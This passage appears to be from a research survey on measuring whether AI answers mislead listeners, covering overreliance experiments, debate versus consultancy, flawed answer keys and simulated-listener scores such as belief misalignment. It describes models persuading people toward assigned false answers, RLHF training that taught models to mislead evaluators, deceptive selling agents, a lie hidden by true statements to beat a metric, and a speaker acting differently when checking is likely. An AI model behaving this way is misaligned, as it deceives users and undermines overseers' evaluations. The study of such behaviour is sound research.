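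People can agree with the AI without relying on it. In the first column, people who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time, so the plain answers added only 22.5 percentage points of agreement.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found much larger effects of wording in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They asked 25 Americans whether they would rely on an AI agent for the capitals of obscure countries or look up the answer later, showing them only the opening words of each reply. Participants relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" and also after plain ones such as "The answer is", but looked up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge. The result for plain openings matters because assistants mostly answer plainly. When Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine models in 2023 without asking for a statement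 of certainty, only 5% of the replies contained one.

A hedge changed agreement by a few points in the medical study and by about 80 points in the trivia game, probably because the trivia players had only the wording to judge by, while the medical participants saw a full answer with links.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used the same kind of task to compare languages. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual participants judged 30 replies in English and 30 in the other language, so that differences between people would not be mistaken for differences between languages. The researchers calculated overreliance risk by multiplying the rate at which participants relied on confident openings by the share of a model's confident answers that were wrong.

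| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident openings | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Confident GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the participants also relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese. This is apparently because hedging is so common in Japanese that it signals little doubt. An assistant whose phrases are calibrated for someone reading in English can therefore mislead the same person reading in Japanese.

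The product assumes that people accept confident wrong answers as often as confident right ones (d′ = 0). This had to be true in this task because participants never saw the answers. People who see a complete answer may notice some of the errors, so the risk figures are better for comparing languages than for predicting how often people will be misled.

### Learning from a bad record

People might learn over time which assistants to trust. Zhou and colleagues tested this with new groups of 25 people, who played 50 rounds and got feedback on their decision after each one. With an agent that was always right when it sounded confident and always wrong when it hedged, players made the best decision in 97% of rounds.

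Another group met an agent that gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They made good decisions in 76% of those rounds and only 86% of the remaining 30, although the agent's wording was reliable by then. A third group, whose agent hedged five right answers early on, made good decisions only 66% of the time at first but later reached 98%, so overconfidence did more lasting damage than excessive hedging. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth of players to screen out careless ones, which probably makes the results look better than they were.

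Feedback after every answer is rare outside a laboratory. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who received such feedback with people who did not. In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got 49% right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. Depending on the student, the advisor was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about.

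In that last conversation, 95% of students adopted the answer of the advisor that had always been right, 80% that of the mixed one, and 61% that of the advisor that had been wrong all four times. Some unsure students would have switched by chance. Someone with confidence *c* in a two-choice answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty, would switch with probability (1 − *c*)/2 if they answered again. Average confidence was 21%, so about 40% would be expected to switch by chance. The always-wrong advisor's 61% was still above that baseline, although students rated that advisor as frequently incorrect, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Persuasion was no weaker when the assigned answer was false. The share of students with the right answer was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

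A second experiment, with 128 students, left out the feedback, and the advisor's record made no significant difference. Across the whole series, Jones and colleagues report that helpful advisors persuaded participants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% when there was feedback, compared with 38% and 48% without it. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the later experiments ended on questions about which participants felt sure. In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%.

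The advisor was trying to persuade, so this was a harsher test than an assistant that makes honest mistakes would be. But students without feedback had no way to find out that the earlier advice was wrong, so they would have the same difficulty with honest mistakes.

### When acceptance stands for belief

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a listener and a wrong one 0, and checking always finds the right answer but takes time and effort worth *k*. A listener who believes the assistant's answer with probability *p* expects to gain *p* by accepting it and 1 − *k* by checking it, and so should accept when *p* is above 1 − *k*. If *k* is 0.05, the listener should accept only when *p* is above 0.95. If time pressure raises *k* to 0.4, that threshold falls to 0.6. Acceptance can therefore rise because the assistant has become more convincing or because people are busier. The difference matters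 when acceptance is used for training, as in a method that fine-tunes a speaker on whether a listener accepts its answers. Training on human approval has also led people to accept more wrong answers.

Researchers can hold the effort of checking constant, but the level they choose affects what acceptance rates measure. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had each participant judge 15 AI answers with the help of a source PDF or other supporting material. The researchers discarded judgements by people who had not opened enough of the material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. This is a sensible way to compare the materials, but the acceptance rates describe people who check, and many users surely don't.

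Acceptance may also stay the same while checking changes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in an answer. Marking individual tokens (words or word fragments) raised agreement with the AI without helping people detect errors. Marking the relations that an answer asserts did not change agreement, but people followed fewer links and searched the web less. If only acceptance had been measured, marking relations would have seemed harmless.

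People may accept a wrong answer that they already believed. In an experiment with an assistant named Theta, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that participants were less confident when Theta was right than when it was wrong (4.82 against 5.10 on the rating scale). When Theta was right, they also took longer (71 seconds against 63) and asked more follow-up questions. One explanation is that the right answers were counterintuitive, so Theta's errors agreed with what people already thought. Theta would then have failed to correct these people more than it misled them. Asking for listeners' own answers beforehand, as Jones and colleagues did, makes it possible to distinguish people who were misled from people who were already wrong.

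Some listeners would have given no answer without the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) asked participants six questions about films, chosen to be hard for people and likely to make the model invent an answer. Participants who could consult the model were less willing to say "I don't know", even when its advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The two-by-two table has no cell for a change from "I don't know" to a wrong answer, but a belief measure would show it as a move away from 0.5.

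Measuring acceptance also misses cases where people's beliefs shift but they don't change sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, such shifts occurred in 37.7% of trials, while participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0%.

Finally, a listener can accept a wrong answer for good reasons. Suppose an assistant gives 50 answers that each have a 0.9 chance of being right and 50 that each have a 0.5 chance, and a listener perceives these chances exactly. The listener accepts only the first 50, because a mistake would do serious harm. On average, 45 of the accepted answers and 25 of the rejected ones are right. The listener has then accepted 5 of the 30 wrong answers, an overreliance of 17%, and rejected 25 of the 70 right ones, an underreliance of 36%. Yet the listener's beliefs are calibrated and every decision was sensible. To reduce overreliance to zero, this listener would have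 to reject every answer.

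## What must be known to call a belief accurate

A misleadingness score measures how far a belief is from the fact, so researchers cannot compute it without knowing the fact. The gearbox fault in the used-car example was stipulated, but real studies need a source for their facts. That source limits which questions researchers can ask and how much their scores mean.

### Where the fact comes from

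The easiest source of correct answers is an existing answer key. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two. For QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. For APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed all the human-written tests for its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

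Answer keys let researchers score thousands of answers, but only because someone carefully checked the correct answers beforehand. Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a QuALITY question was right, using the passage and a model's argument. Even before the researchers trained the model on human approval, the readers were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A key also restricts a study to questions with short, settled answers. It can be less reliable than it appears, since a program that passes 34 tests may still fail on another input.

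Researchers can avoid the checking by inventing the facts, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their house for sale. The answer key then can't be wrong, and the researchers know exactly what the speaker knew and left out. But listeners still bring their own knowledge. The same researchers' nutrition task lists "herbal teas boost energy" as false, and a listener who drinks maté, a caffeinated herbal tea, has good reason to disagree.

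Other facts become known only later, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a car will break down within a year, so neither the speaker nor the listener can have memorised the answer. But the researcher has to wait for the outcome, and the advice can change it. A buyer who hears that the gearbox is failing may have it replaced, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.

For many practical questions, expert consensus is the best available standard of accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. It excluded claims whose truth was likely to change with time, which is sensible but also removes much of what people ask about during an epidemic. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably judge whether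 an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or health advice is clinically appropriate. Using a second AI model as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because two models can agree with each other and both disagree with the experts. Experts can also be wrong, in which case this standard counts a listener who moves from the mistaken consensus to the truth as misled.

Some questions, such as "Should the city close its centre to cars?", have no factually correct answer because they depend on what people value. For these, a researcher can measure only how far an AI's answer moved opinion. Beliefs about related facts, such as how many shops lost sales during a trial closure, can still be scored for accuracy. Disputed factual claims are harder. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and counted ratings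 of "Unsupported" and "Disputed" as "Inaccurate". This is reasonable for deciding whether an assistant should state a sentence as fact. It would be an odd standard for beliefs, because under squared-error scoring a listener who gave an unresolved claim a probability of 0.5 would be penalised 0.25, while one who gave it a probability of 0 would not be penalised.

### Truth and warranted belief

A belief is *warranted* if it fits the evidence the person has, whether or not it turns out to be true. Suppose rain falls on 70% of days with a certain weather pattern. One listener gives rain a probability of 0.7 on each such day. Another, whose assistant overstates the forecast, gives it 0.9.

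| | Loss on a rainy day | Loss on a dry day | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener at 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Listener at 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The listener who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 has the best possible belief but still gets a penalty of 0.49 on a dry day. The overconfident listener scores better on seven days out of ten. The first listener scores better only on average, and the average gap of 0.04 takes about 84 days to reach two standard errors.

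If the true probability of an event is *p* and the listener's belief is *b*, the expected Brier loss is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*b* − *p*)²

The first term, 0.21 here, comes from the randomness of the weather, and no speaker can reduce it. The second is the listener's error, which is 0 for one listener and 0.04 for the other. Scoring directly against *p* would remove the first term, but that requires knowing *p*. We can estimate *p* for rain from a long weather record, but for the failure of a particular company, it isn't clear which other companies to count when estimating it.

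We can measure how accurate beliefs are without knowing the true probabilities if we have many outcomes. Band and colleagues treat the truth about a question as a probability distribution over its possible answers, although their data contain only one answer per question. Their scoring rule is strictly proper, so the forecast that matches this distribution scores best on average.

A third standard is whether the belief matches what the evidence shown to the listener supports. Suppose a car that has passed its inspection has a 0.30 chance of needing a costly repair, and a car that has passed but has a faulty gearbox has a 0.90 chance. The assistant knows about both the inspection and the faulty gearbox but mentions only the inspection. The buyer comes to believe that the chance of a costly repair is 0.30, and the car does need the repair.

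| Standard | Value | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer's evidence supports | 0.30 | 0 |
| What the assistant's evidence supports | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| What happened | 1 | 0.49 |

The buyer reasoned perfectly from the evidence they saw, so their belief was accurate when judged by that evidence. This standard tests the listener's reasoning but doesn't test whether the speaker selected the evidence to show. A researcher who wants to know whether the assistant was candid should judge the belief by what the assistant's own evidence supported, as Bertomeu and Cheynel do in their model. That requires knowing what evidence the assistant had. The outcome is the better standard for whether the assistant was useful, since it also counts what the assistant failed to find out against it.

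A source document can supply the middle row of the table. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied news previews, the headline and picture shown on social media, which can be accurate and still misleading. They had a language model write down what a reader would understand from the preview alone, and then from the full article. They counted a preview as misleading if the difference substantially changed the nature or implications of the event. One preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on criminals, while the article stresses public worry about heavy-handed operations against ordinary immigrants.

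Here, a belief counts as accurate if it matches the article, even where the article is wrong. Li and colleagues kept only previews that two different models labelled the same way, which left 6,000, half of them misleading. These labels agreed with those of three human annotators more than 94% of the time, partly because the filter had removed many of the previews on which careful readers might disagree.

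### Which propositions to score

A score depends on which propositions the researcher tests, as the gearbox example showed, and on how much weight each one gets. In another of Abdulhai and colleagues' tasks, a charity worker asks for a donation. The worker knows five facts about the charity: its staff size, how much it has raised, how many children it has helped, its next project, and that only 65% of donations go directly to helping children, compared with over 80% at competing charities.

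Suppose the worker mentions the first four and leaves out the costs. The donor starts at 0.5 on all five propositions and rises to 0.9 on the four mentioned. But the charity now sounds so well run that the donor's belief in the fifth, that less of the money reaches children than elsewhere, falls to 0.2.

| Propositions and weights | Misleadingness score |
|---|---|
| Only the four facts the worker mentioned | −0.24 |
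| All five, equally weighted | −0.11 |
| All five, with half the weight on costs | +0.075 |

Whether the donor counts as informed or misled depends on whether one proposition's weight is above or below 38%. Abdulhai and colleagues give every fact the same weight, so the size of the staff matters as much as where the money goes. They also acknowledge that their measures may miss subtler forms of deception, such as manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity.

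One principled way to set weights is by what the listener will do with the belief. If a belief about staff numbers could not change whether or how much a donor gives, an error in it does not matter, but an error about costs may send the money to the wrong charity. This works well when everyone faces the same decision. When one user wants to donate and another wants to apply for a job, the same answer needs two sets of weights, because staff numbers matter to the applicant.

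Somebody also has to write the propositions. Drawing them from the answer is the worst choice, because it leads to the case in the first row of the table. Drawing them from the user's question is better, but users often don't know what they ought to ask. *Beyond Precision* (2026) makes this point about measures of factual coverage, and takes its reference facts from outside sources, weighting them by relevance and salience. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary reflects one fact in its source. Someone still has to choose that fact. The test then alters the fact in the source and checks whether the summary becomes less likely under a language model. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't reflect the fact.

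*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including missing background, comparisons, consequences, who was responsible, and how severe a risk is. The list could serve as a checklist for writing propositions. The charity worker's omission is a missing comparison. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined what remained of news stories after language models had discussed them, and found that counting the remaining facts is not enough, because losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence can make them misleading even when many remain.

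A listener-based score needs no special penalty for omissions, because the researcher can ask about the missing fact, and any wrong inference the listener draws from the omission adds to the error. But the question has to be about the conclusion the listener reaches. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six open-weight language models passages that were true but did not apply to the question. An example would be a dosage rule for adults beside a question about a child. On questions they otherwise got right, the models often chose the wrong answer that the passage suggested, even when they had separately judged that the passage did not apply. If people behave the same way, a listener could correctly answer "does this rule cover children?" and still give the child the wrong dose.

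The alternative is to let listeners state their conclusions in their own words, much as Li and colleagues had their model do. This catches false beliefs that no researcher thought of, but someone then has the difficult task of deciding whether each free-text conclusion matches the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to collect free-text conclusions from a few listeners first and turn the common ones into propositions for everyone else.

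### When the key is wrong

Errors in the answer key add noise and can also bias comparisons between assistants. Suppose two assistants are always right, and listeners start at 0.5 on every proposition. The bold assistant moves them to 0.9 in the true answer and the cautious one moves them to 0.8. With a perfect key, the bold assistant scores 0.01 − 0.25 = −0.24 and the cautious one 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21, so the bold one does better, since lower scores are better. On an item where the key is wrong, they score +0.56 and +0.39, so the cautious one does better.

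| Share of wrong items in the key | Bold assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| 5% | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| 15% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 25% | −0.04 | −0.06 |

Both assistants look worse than they are, and above 15% their ranking reverses. A bad answer key therefore penalises justified confidence, and an assistant trained against it will learn to hedge.

Worse, errors in the answer key are often not random. If the key repeats a popular misconception, an assistant that spreads the misconception scores −0.24 on that item and an assistant that corrects it scores +0.56. Danry and colleagues' experiment included such an item, which counted a plane's black box as black. Rechecking the key helps, but a developer who rechecks only the items on which their assistant did badly will find the errors that lower its score and miss the ones that raise it. Rechecking a random sample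 of items avoids this bias.

### Questions that nobody can check

In all the examples so far, someone could determine whether the listener's belief was accurate. AI systems increasingly answer questions for which there may be no such person, such as whether a very long proof is sound. The argument against using listener measures for these questions is as follows.

1. A misleadingness score needs the fact, or at least a good estimate of its probability.
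2. On some questions, even the best human experts cannot tell whether an AI system's answer is right.
3. No test, later event or other source supplies the fact for those questions.
4. So nobody can compute a misleadingness score for answers to them.
5. How a speaker behaves on questions that people can check is no guide to how it behaves on these.
6. So listener measures cannot show whether a speaker misleads people on the questions where they depend on it most.

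We can sometimes show that an assistant misleads people on average without knowing the true answer. Suppose two random groups start at a probability of 0.5 for "yes" on a question that nobody can settle. An assistant instructed to argue for "yes" moves one group to 0.8, and the same assistant instructed to argue for "no" moves the other to 0.2. Whichever answer is true, one group's squared-error loss is 0.04 and the other's is 0.64. The average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.34, so the assistant has misled its listeners on average, with a score of +0.09. This result doesn't identify which group was misled, but it shows that the assistant's persuasiveness on this question doesn't depend on being right.

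Whether experts can check an answer depends on how much time and help they have. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers given three minutes did little better than guessing on questions that other readers had settled without a time limit. Help can also come from AI, and several recent experiments have measured how much it adds.

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users and treated labels from high-quality human raters as the correct answers. People recruited online judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly on their own, and an AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% correctly. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the people. The researchers then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output on such difficult sentences.

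| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people with this evidence judged the difficult sentences by majority vote and the AI judged the rest. In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, people alone were right 82.7% of the time and the evidence no longer helped. A display that included the AI's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

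*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for court staff who review rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers worked faster with it and sometimes relied on it too much, but they caught most of its mistakes. The paper suggests looking for gains from AI assistance in tasks where people can check an answer faster than they could produce it. These may include many questions that experts could never have answered themselves.

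*Debate* is a more ambitious form of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides, in the hope that each system will expose the other's errors. It is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Over 448 sessions of debate between two copies of GPT-4o, the share of correct judgements rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 sessions of consultancy, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer against a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time.

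The results for judges' confidence are less encouraging. Their Brier loss was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering 50% to every claim would have scored 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and much worse after consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used newer debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Accuracy before debate was below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. The debate percentages match 38 and 53 correct judges out of 92, and if 92 people guessed at random,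 at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time. So debate corrected people, but the experiment is weak evidence that it leaves them more accurate than chance.

Judges' confidence was more informative. Across the debate and group-deliberation conditions, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

AI judges, which would be cheaper, gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. AI critics also tend to agree too readily. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones in all five pairings of models. In the most lopsided pairing, they endorsed wrong answers in 20.2% of cases and objected to right ones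 in 1.7%.

Carro and colleagues summarise earlier work as finding that debate helps when the debaters can quote a text the judge can't see, but not reliably otherwise. Jain and colleagues' result for quoted evidence supports the same conclusion. Help seems to work by giving people something they can verify, so it should make listener measures more usable on difficult questions that break down into checkable pieces, but much less so on questions that don't. All of these experiments had an answer key, so none measured how well assisted judges do on questions that have no key.

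When the answer to a question is not yet known, researchers can sometimes wait for it. For example, they can record listeners' beliefs about a drug today and score them when the trial results are published. This does not work for questions that are never settled, and the assistant may be out of use by the time the beliefs can be scored. Questions that are settled quickly may also differ from the others.

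The remaining premise is that a speaker's behaviour on checkable questions does not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can test a version of this by training a speaker on questions that ordinary listeners can check and testing it on questions that only specialists can. Band and colleagues trained their model on ordinary question–answer pairs because users' real decisions are hard to collect. They found that its calibration carried over to scientific questions and to biographies.

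There is little evidence of transfer between a listener's own beliefs. When Carro and colleagues held a debate on one subtopic and then asked judges about another, accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the difference was not significant. They interpret the result as a sign of transfer because it is close to the 57.6% accuracy of judges who were asked about the subtopic they had seen debated. But the confidence interval for the difference between these two accuracies runs from −15 to +13 points, so there may have been no transfer.

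Even a successful test of the speaker covers only questions that somebody can already answer. Applying the result to harder questions assumes that nothing relevant changes beyond that point, and this assumption is weakest for a speaker that can tell which of its answers people will be able to check. Researchers could test for this by giving the speaker the same checkable questions with and without signs that someone will verify the answers, then comparing the beliefs listeners form. Debate and similar methods of supervising more capable systems are still mostly a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

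## A language model in the listener's place

Human listeners are slow, and AI systems produce far more answers than researchers could pay people to read. Abdulhai and colleagues generated 24,457 conversations for their work on deception, had human annotators rate 60 of them, and relied on language models for the rest.

### Judge and listener

A language model can replace a person as either a *judge* or a *listener*. The judge rates how misleading the text is. The listener stands in for someone who has received the text and reports what that person would now believe. Only the listener's output can go into the misleadingness score.

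The two roles also require different information. A judge must be told about the gearbox to identify the used-car reply as misleading, but a listener is useful only if it has not been told.

*RCMN*, the classification scheme for misleading public messages, comes with a benchmark that shows how hard the judge's task is. It contains 2,216 fact-checked public statements, mostly from politicians and social media. Five models received each statement with a few lines about the speaker, date and setting, but without the fact-check. They had to choose which of six mechanisms (such as omission, exaggeration or unsupported inference) made the statement misleading, or label it "not misleading".

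The benchmark scores each of its seven categories by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, and then averages the scores. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 0.170, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.383 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.520. Claude Fable 5 did better on exaggeration (0.647) than on omission (0.463), probably because an inflated number is visible in the text, unlike a missing fact. Only 63 of the statements were not misleading, so the benchmark barely tests whether a judge can recognise one that isn't misleading.

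The same models did much better when they had to write down what a reader would probably conclude. Between 84% and 97% of their interpretations fully matched the reference. But a language model had drafted the reference interpretations and people had only checked them, so part of the match may reflect similarities between language models. The context lines also let a model guess the intended conclusion with little need to imagine a reader. For example, one statement is a governor's post that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion, and its context line explains that he was criticising President Biden's economic policies.

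Judges' ratings may also be a poor guide to what readers learn. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) tested people on the content of science news before and after they read it. A language model judge's ratings of the articles had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's ratings. None of the automatic measures they tried, including the judge's ratings, correlated above 0.30 with how much people learned.

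### Giving a model less to know

A language model is a poor stand-in for a human listener because it has learned too many facts in training. Suppose an answer wrongly casts doubt on a true claim. A person with no firm view lowers their probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.30, which gives a misleadingness score of +0.24. A model that has already learned the fact goes only from 0.95 to 0.93, which gives a score of +0.002 and makes the answer look harmless.

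Using invented facts avoids the problem. In Abdulhai and colleagues' house-selling task, the seller's prompt lists the true features of the house. The buyer's prompt omits them and gives no hint that the seller might lie.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a language model as the listener for answers to real trivia questions. The prompt begins "Pretend you know nothing about the world" and tells the model to accept answers that sound confident and reject all others, whether or not they are right. It then gives two examples, an accepted answer from a speaker who is "100% sure" and a rejected one that the speaker calls a random guess.

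The instruction to ignore prior knowledge did not work well. When the speaker and the listener were the same model, the listener accepted most answers, presumably because it would have given the same ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore used a program to replace the answer with a placeholder, leaving a sentence such as "I'm 100% sure that ... wrote Paradise Lost". The program removes only the exact answer, so a remark about a blind English poet would still reveal that the answer was Milton.

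This listener responds to tone because its designers instructed it to, on the assumption that people do the same. That assumption leaves out anyone who would reject the claim that Dickens wrote *Paradise Lost* no matter how confidently it was stated.

*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a reader model that takes the place of the person who made a request. The model lists the questions this person would need answered to understand the reply, then has to quote the passage that answers each one. In a test on 300 replies, it agreed with the majority of human annotators about as well as individual annotators did. Having to quote stops the model from filling gaps with its own knowledge. But a reader that accepts only what the text states would never conclude from "it passed inspection" that the gearbox is fine, so it can find omissions without being misled by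 them.

Other designs give the listener a definite starting point. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), a simulated student starts with a wrong answer that comes from a particular misconception. The simulation is faithful only if the student switches to the right answer when the teacher's feedback addresses that misconception, and otherwise keeps the old answer or objects. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) keeps a record of what a learner has mastered, misunderstood and remembered. A scoring procedure uses this record to select the learner's answer, so researchers can inspect why the learner gave it.

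### Personas, memory and doubt

Soós and colleagues built their simulated reader one part at a time so that they could see what each part adds. Thirty science and engineering students had answered six questions on each of 30 topics, before and after reading a news article, a paper's abstract or a social media post. The simulated readers then did the same. The researchers compared the two groups' shares of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical.

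| Simulated reader | Mismatch overall | Mismatch by question | Correlation with people's learning gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 4.953 | 5.099 | −0.063 |
| Also plays one of five personas | 4.897 | 4.975 | −0.044 |
| Also answers from a short memory of the text | 4.613 | 4.183 | 0.065 |
| Also may answer "I do not know" | 0.381 | 3.653 | 0.272 |
| Also states a probability for each option | 0.023 | 1.934 | 0.263 |

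The first simulated reader was far too accurate and never answered "I do not know." Giving the model a persona hardly helped, perhaps because a model told to act as an average student still has its own knowledge. The two changes that helped most were allowing "I do not know" as an answer and having the model give a probability for every option, after which a program drew one answer at random according to those probabilities. These changes might have ranked differently if the researchers had added them in another order.

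The complete reader matched the students almost perfectly overall, but much less well question by question, because it often got different questions wrong. Some of the overall match comes from the researchers using the same students' answers to tune the reader and set the mix of personas. Even after this tuning, the reader's answers before reading were more accurate than the students'.

### Reading off a probability

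The researcher also has to get a number from the listener. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked the model whether it accepted an answer and used the probability it gave to the word "yes". They counted the answer as accepted if this probability was above 0.66, the median for the training data, so about half of the training answers count as accepted by definition. Such a listener can rank answers, but its acceptance rate doesn't estimate how many people would accept them. Band and colleagues' simulated reader needs no threshold because it outputs a forecast rather than a decision to accept an answer.

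After each of the speaker's utterances, Abdulhai and colleagues asked a model for its best guess at what the listener believed about each feature. The prompt asked for a single integer, and every belief in their printed examples is 0 or 1. A buyer whose belief rose from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore show no change. The model is also guessing at someone else's beliefs, so its role is somewhere between a judge's and a listener's.

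### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues call their score *belief misalignment*. Here, φ is the list of the features' true values (1 or 0), and *b* is the list of the listener's probabilities.

The naive listener of their formal model, who trusts each stated value with probability 1 − ε, updates by Bayes' rule. With ε = 0.1, a buyer who starts at 0.5 and hears that the house has a garage moves to

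(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The score after *n* utterances by the speaker is

belief misalignment = (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖) / *n*

where ‖φ − *b*‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between truth and belief over all features. Averaging the change after each utterance gives the same result, because the steps in between cancel out. A false belief that the speaker corrects before the end therefore leaves no trace in the score. The division by *n* has a less welcome effect, since a speaker who takes six utterances to create a false belief scores half as much as one who takes three.

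Abdulhai and colleagues compared the score with four others. The last column gives the correlation with the human ratings of deceptiveness.

| Measure | What it computes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | Judge's average rating of each utterance, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of utterances the judge calls false | 0.609 |
| Deception count | Share of utterances the judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
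| Deceptive regret | Average movement of the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | Average movement of the listener's beliefs away from the truth | 0.788 |

One of their examples shows why the judge's counts can fail. A shop assistant is selling a laptop that is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When the customer asks about the touchscreen, the assistant praises a "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up believing that the laptop is light, has a long battery life and has a touchscreen, but the deception count and the deception rating are both at their minimum.

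Deceptive regret fails in the opposite case. An honest seller talks to a buyer who at first believes that a house has all five features, when it has only three. By the end, the buyer is right about all five. Belief misalignment is −0.667, but deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range for this task, because the buyer's beliefs changed a lot during the conversation.

### A lie with a good score

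Belief misalignment also leaves some things unmeasured. Suppose a buyer is the naive listener with ε = 0.1 and starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of five features of a house. The seller lies about one feature, tells the truth about two and leaves out the other two.

| Features | What the seller does | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage | Lies | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Size, basement | Tells the truth | 0.5 each | 0.1 each |
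| Backyard, quiet street | Omits | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Total | | 2.5 | 2.1 |

If the seller used three utterances, the score is (2.1 − 2.5)/3, or about −0.13, so the buyer counts as informed even though the seller lied about the garage. For a naive listener who starts at 0.5 on everything, the score is positive only if lies outnumber true statements, so a seller can offset any lie by adding two harmless true statements.

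If one utterance in three contained the lie, a falsehood count would be 0.33. Comparing the seller with an honest one also exposes the lie. A seller who told the truth about all three features would have left a total error of 1.3, for a score of −0.40. Reporting each feature's score separately would be simpler still, and would show the +0.4 on the garage before any averaging.

### What the human ratings validate

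The deception rating came last in the comparison, even though the judge and the annotators had much the same task, rating deceptiveness from 1 to 5. Both belief-based measures did better, which is some evidence, from a small sample, for using a listener instead of a judge. But the annotators never reported their own beliefs, so the correlations cannot confirm the model's estimates of belief.

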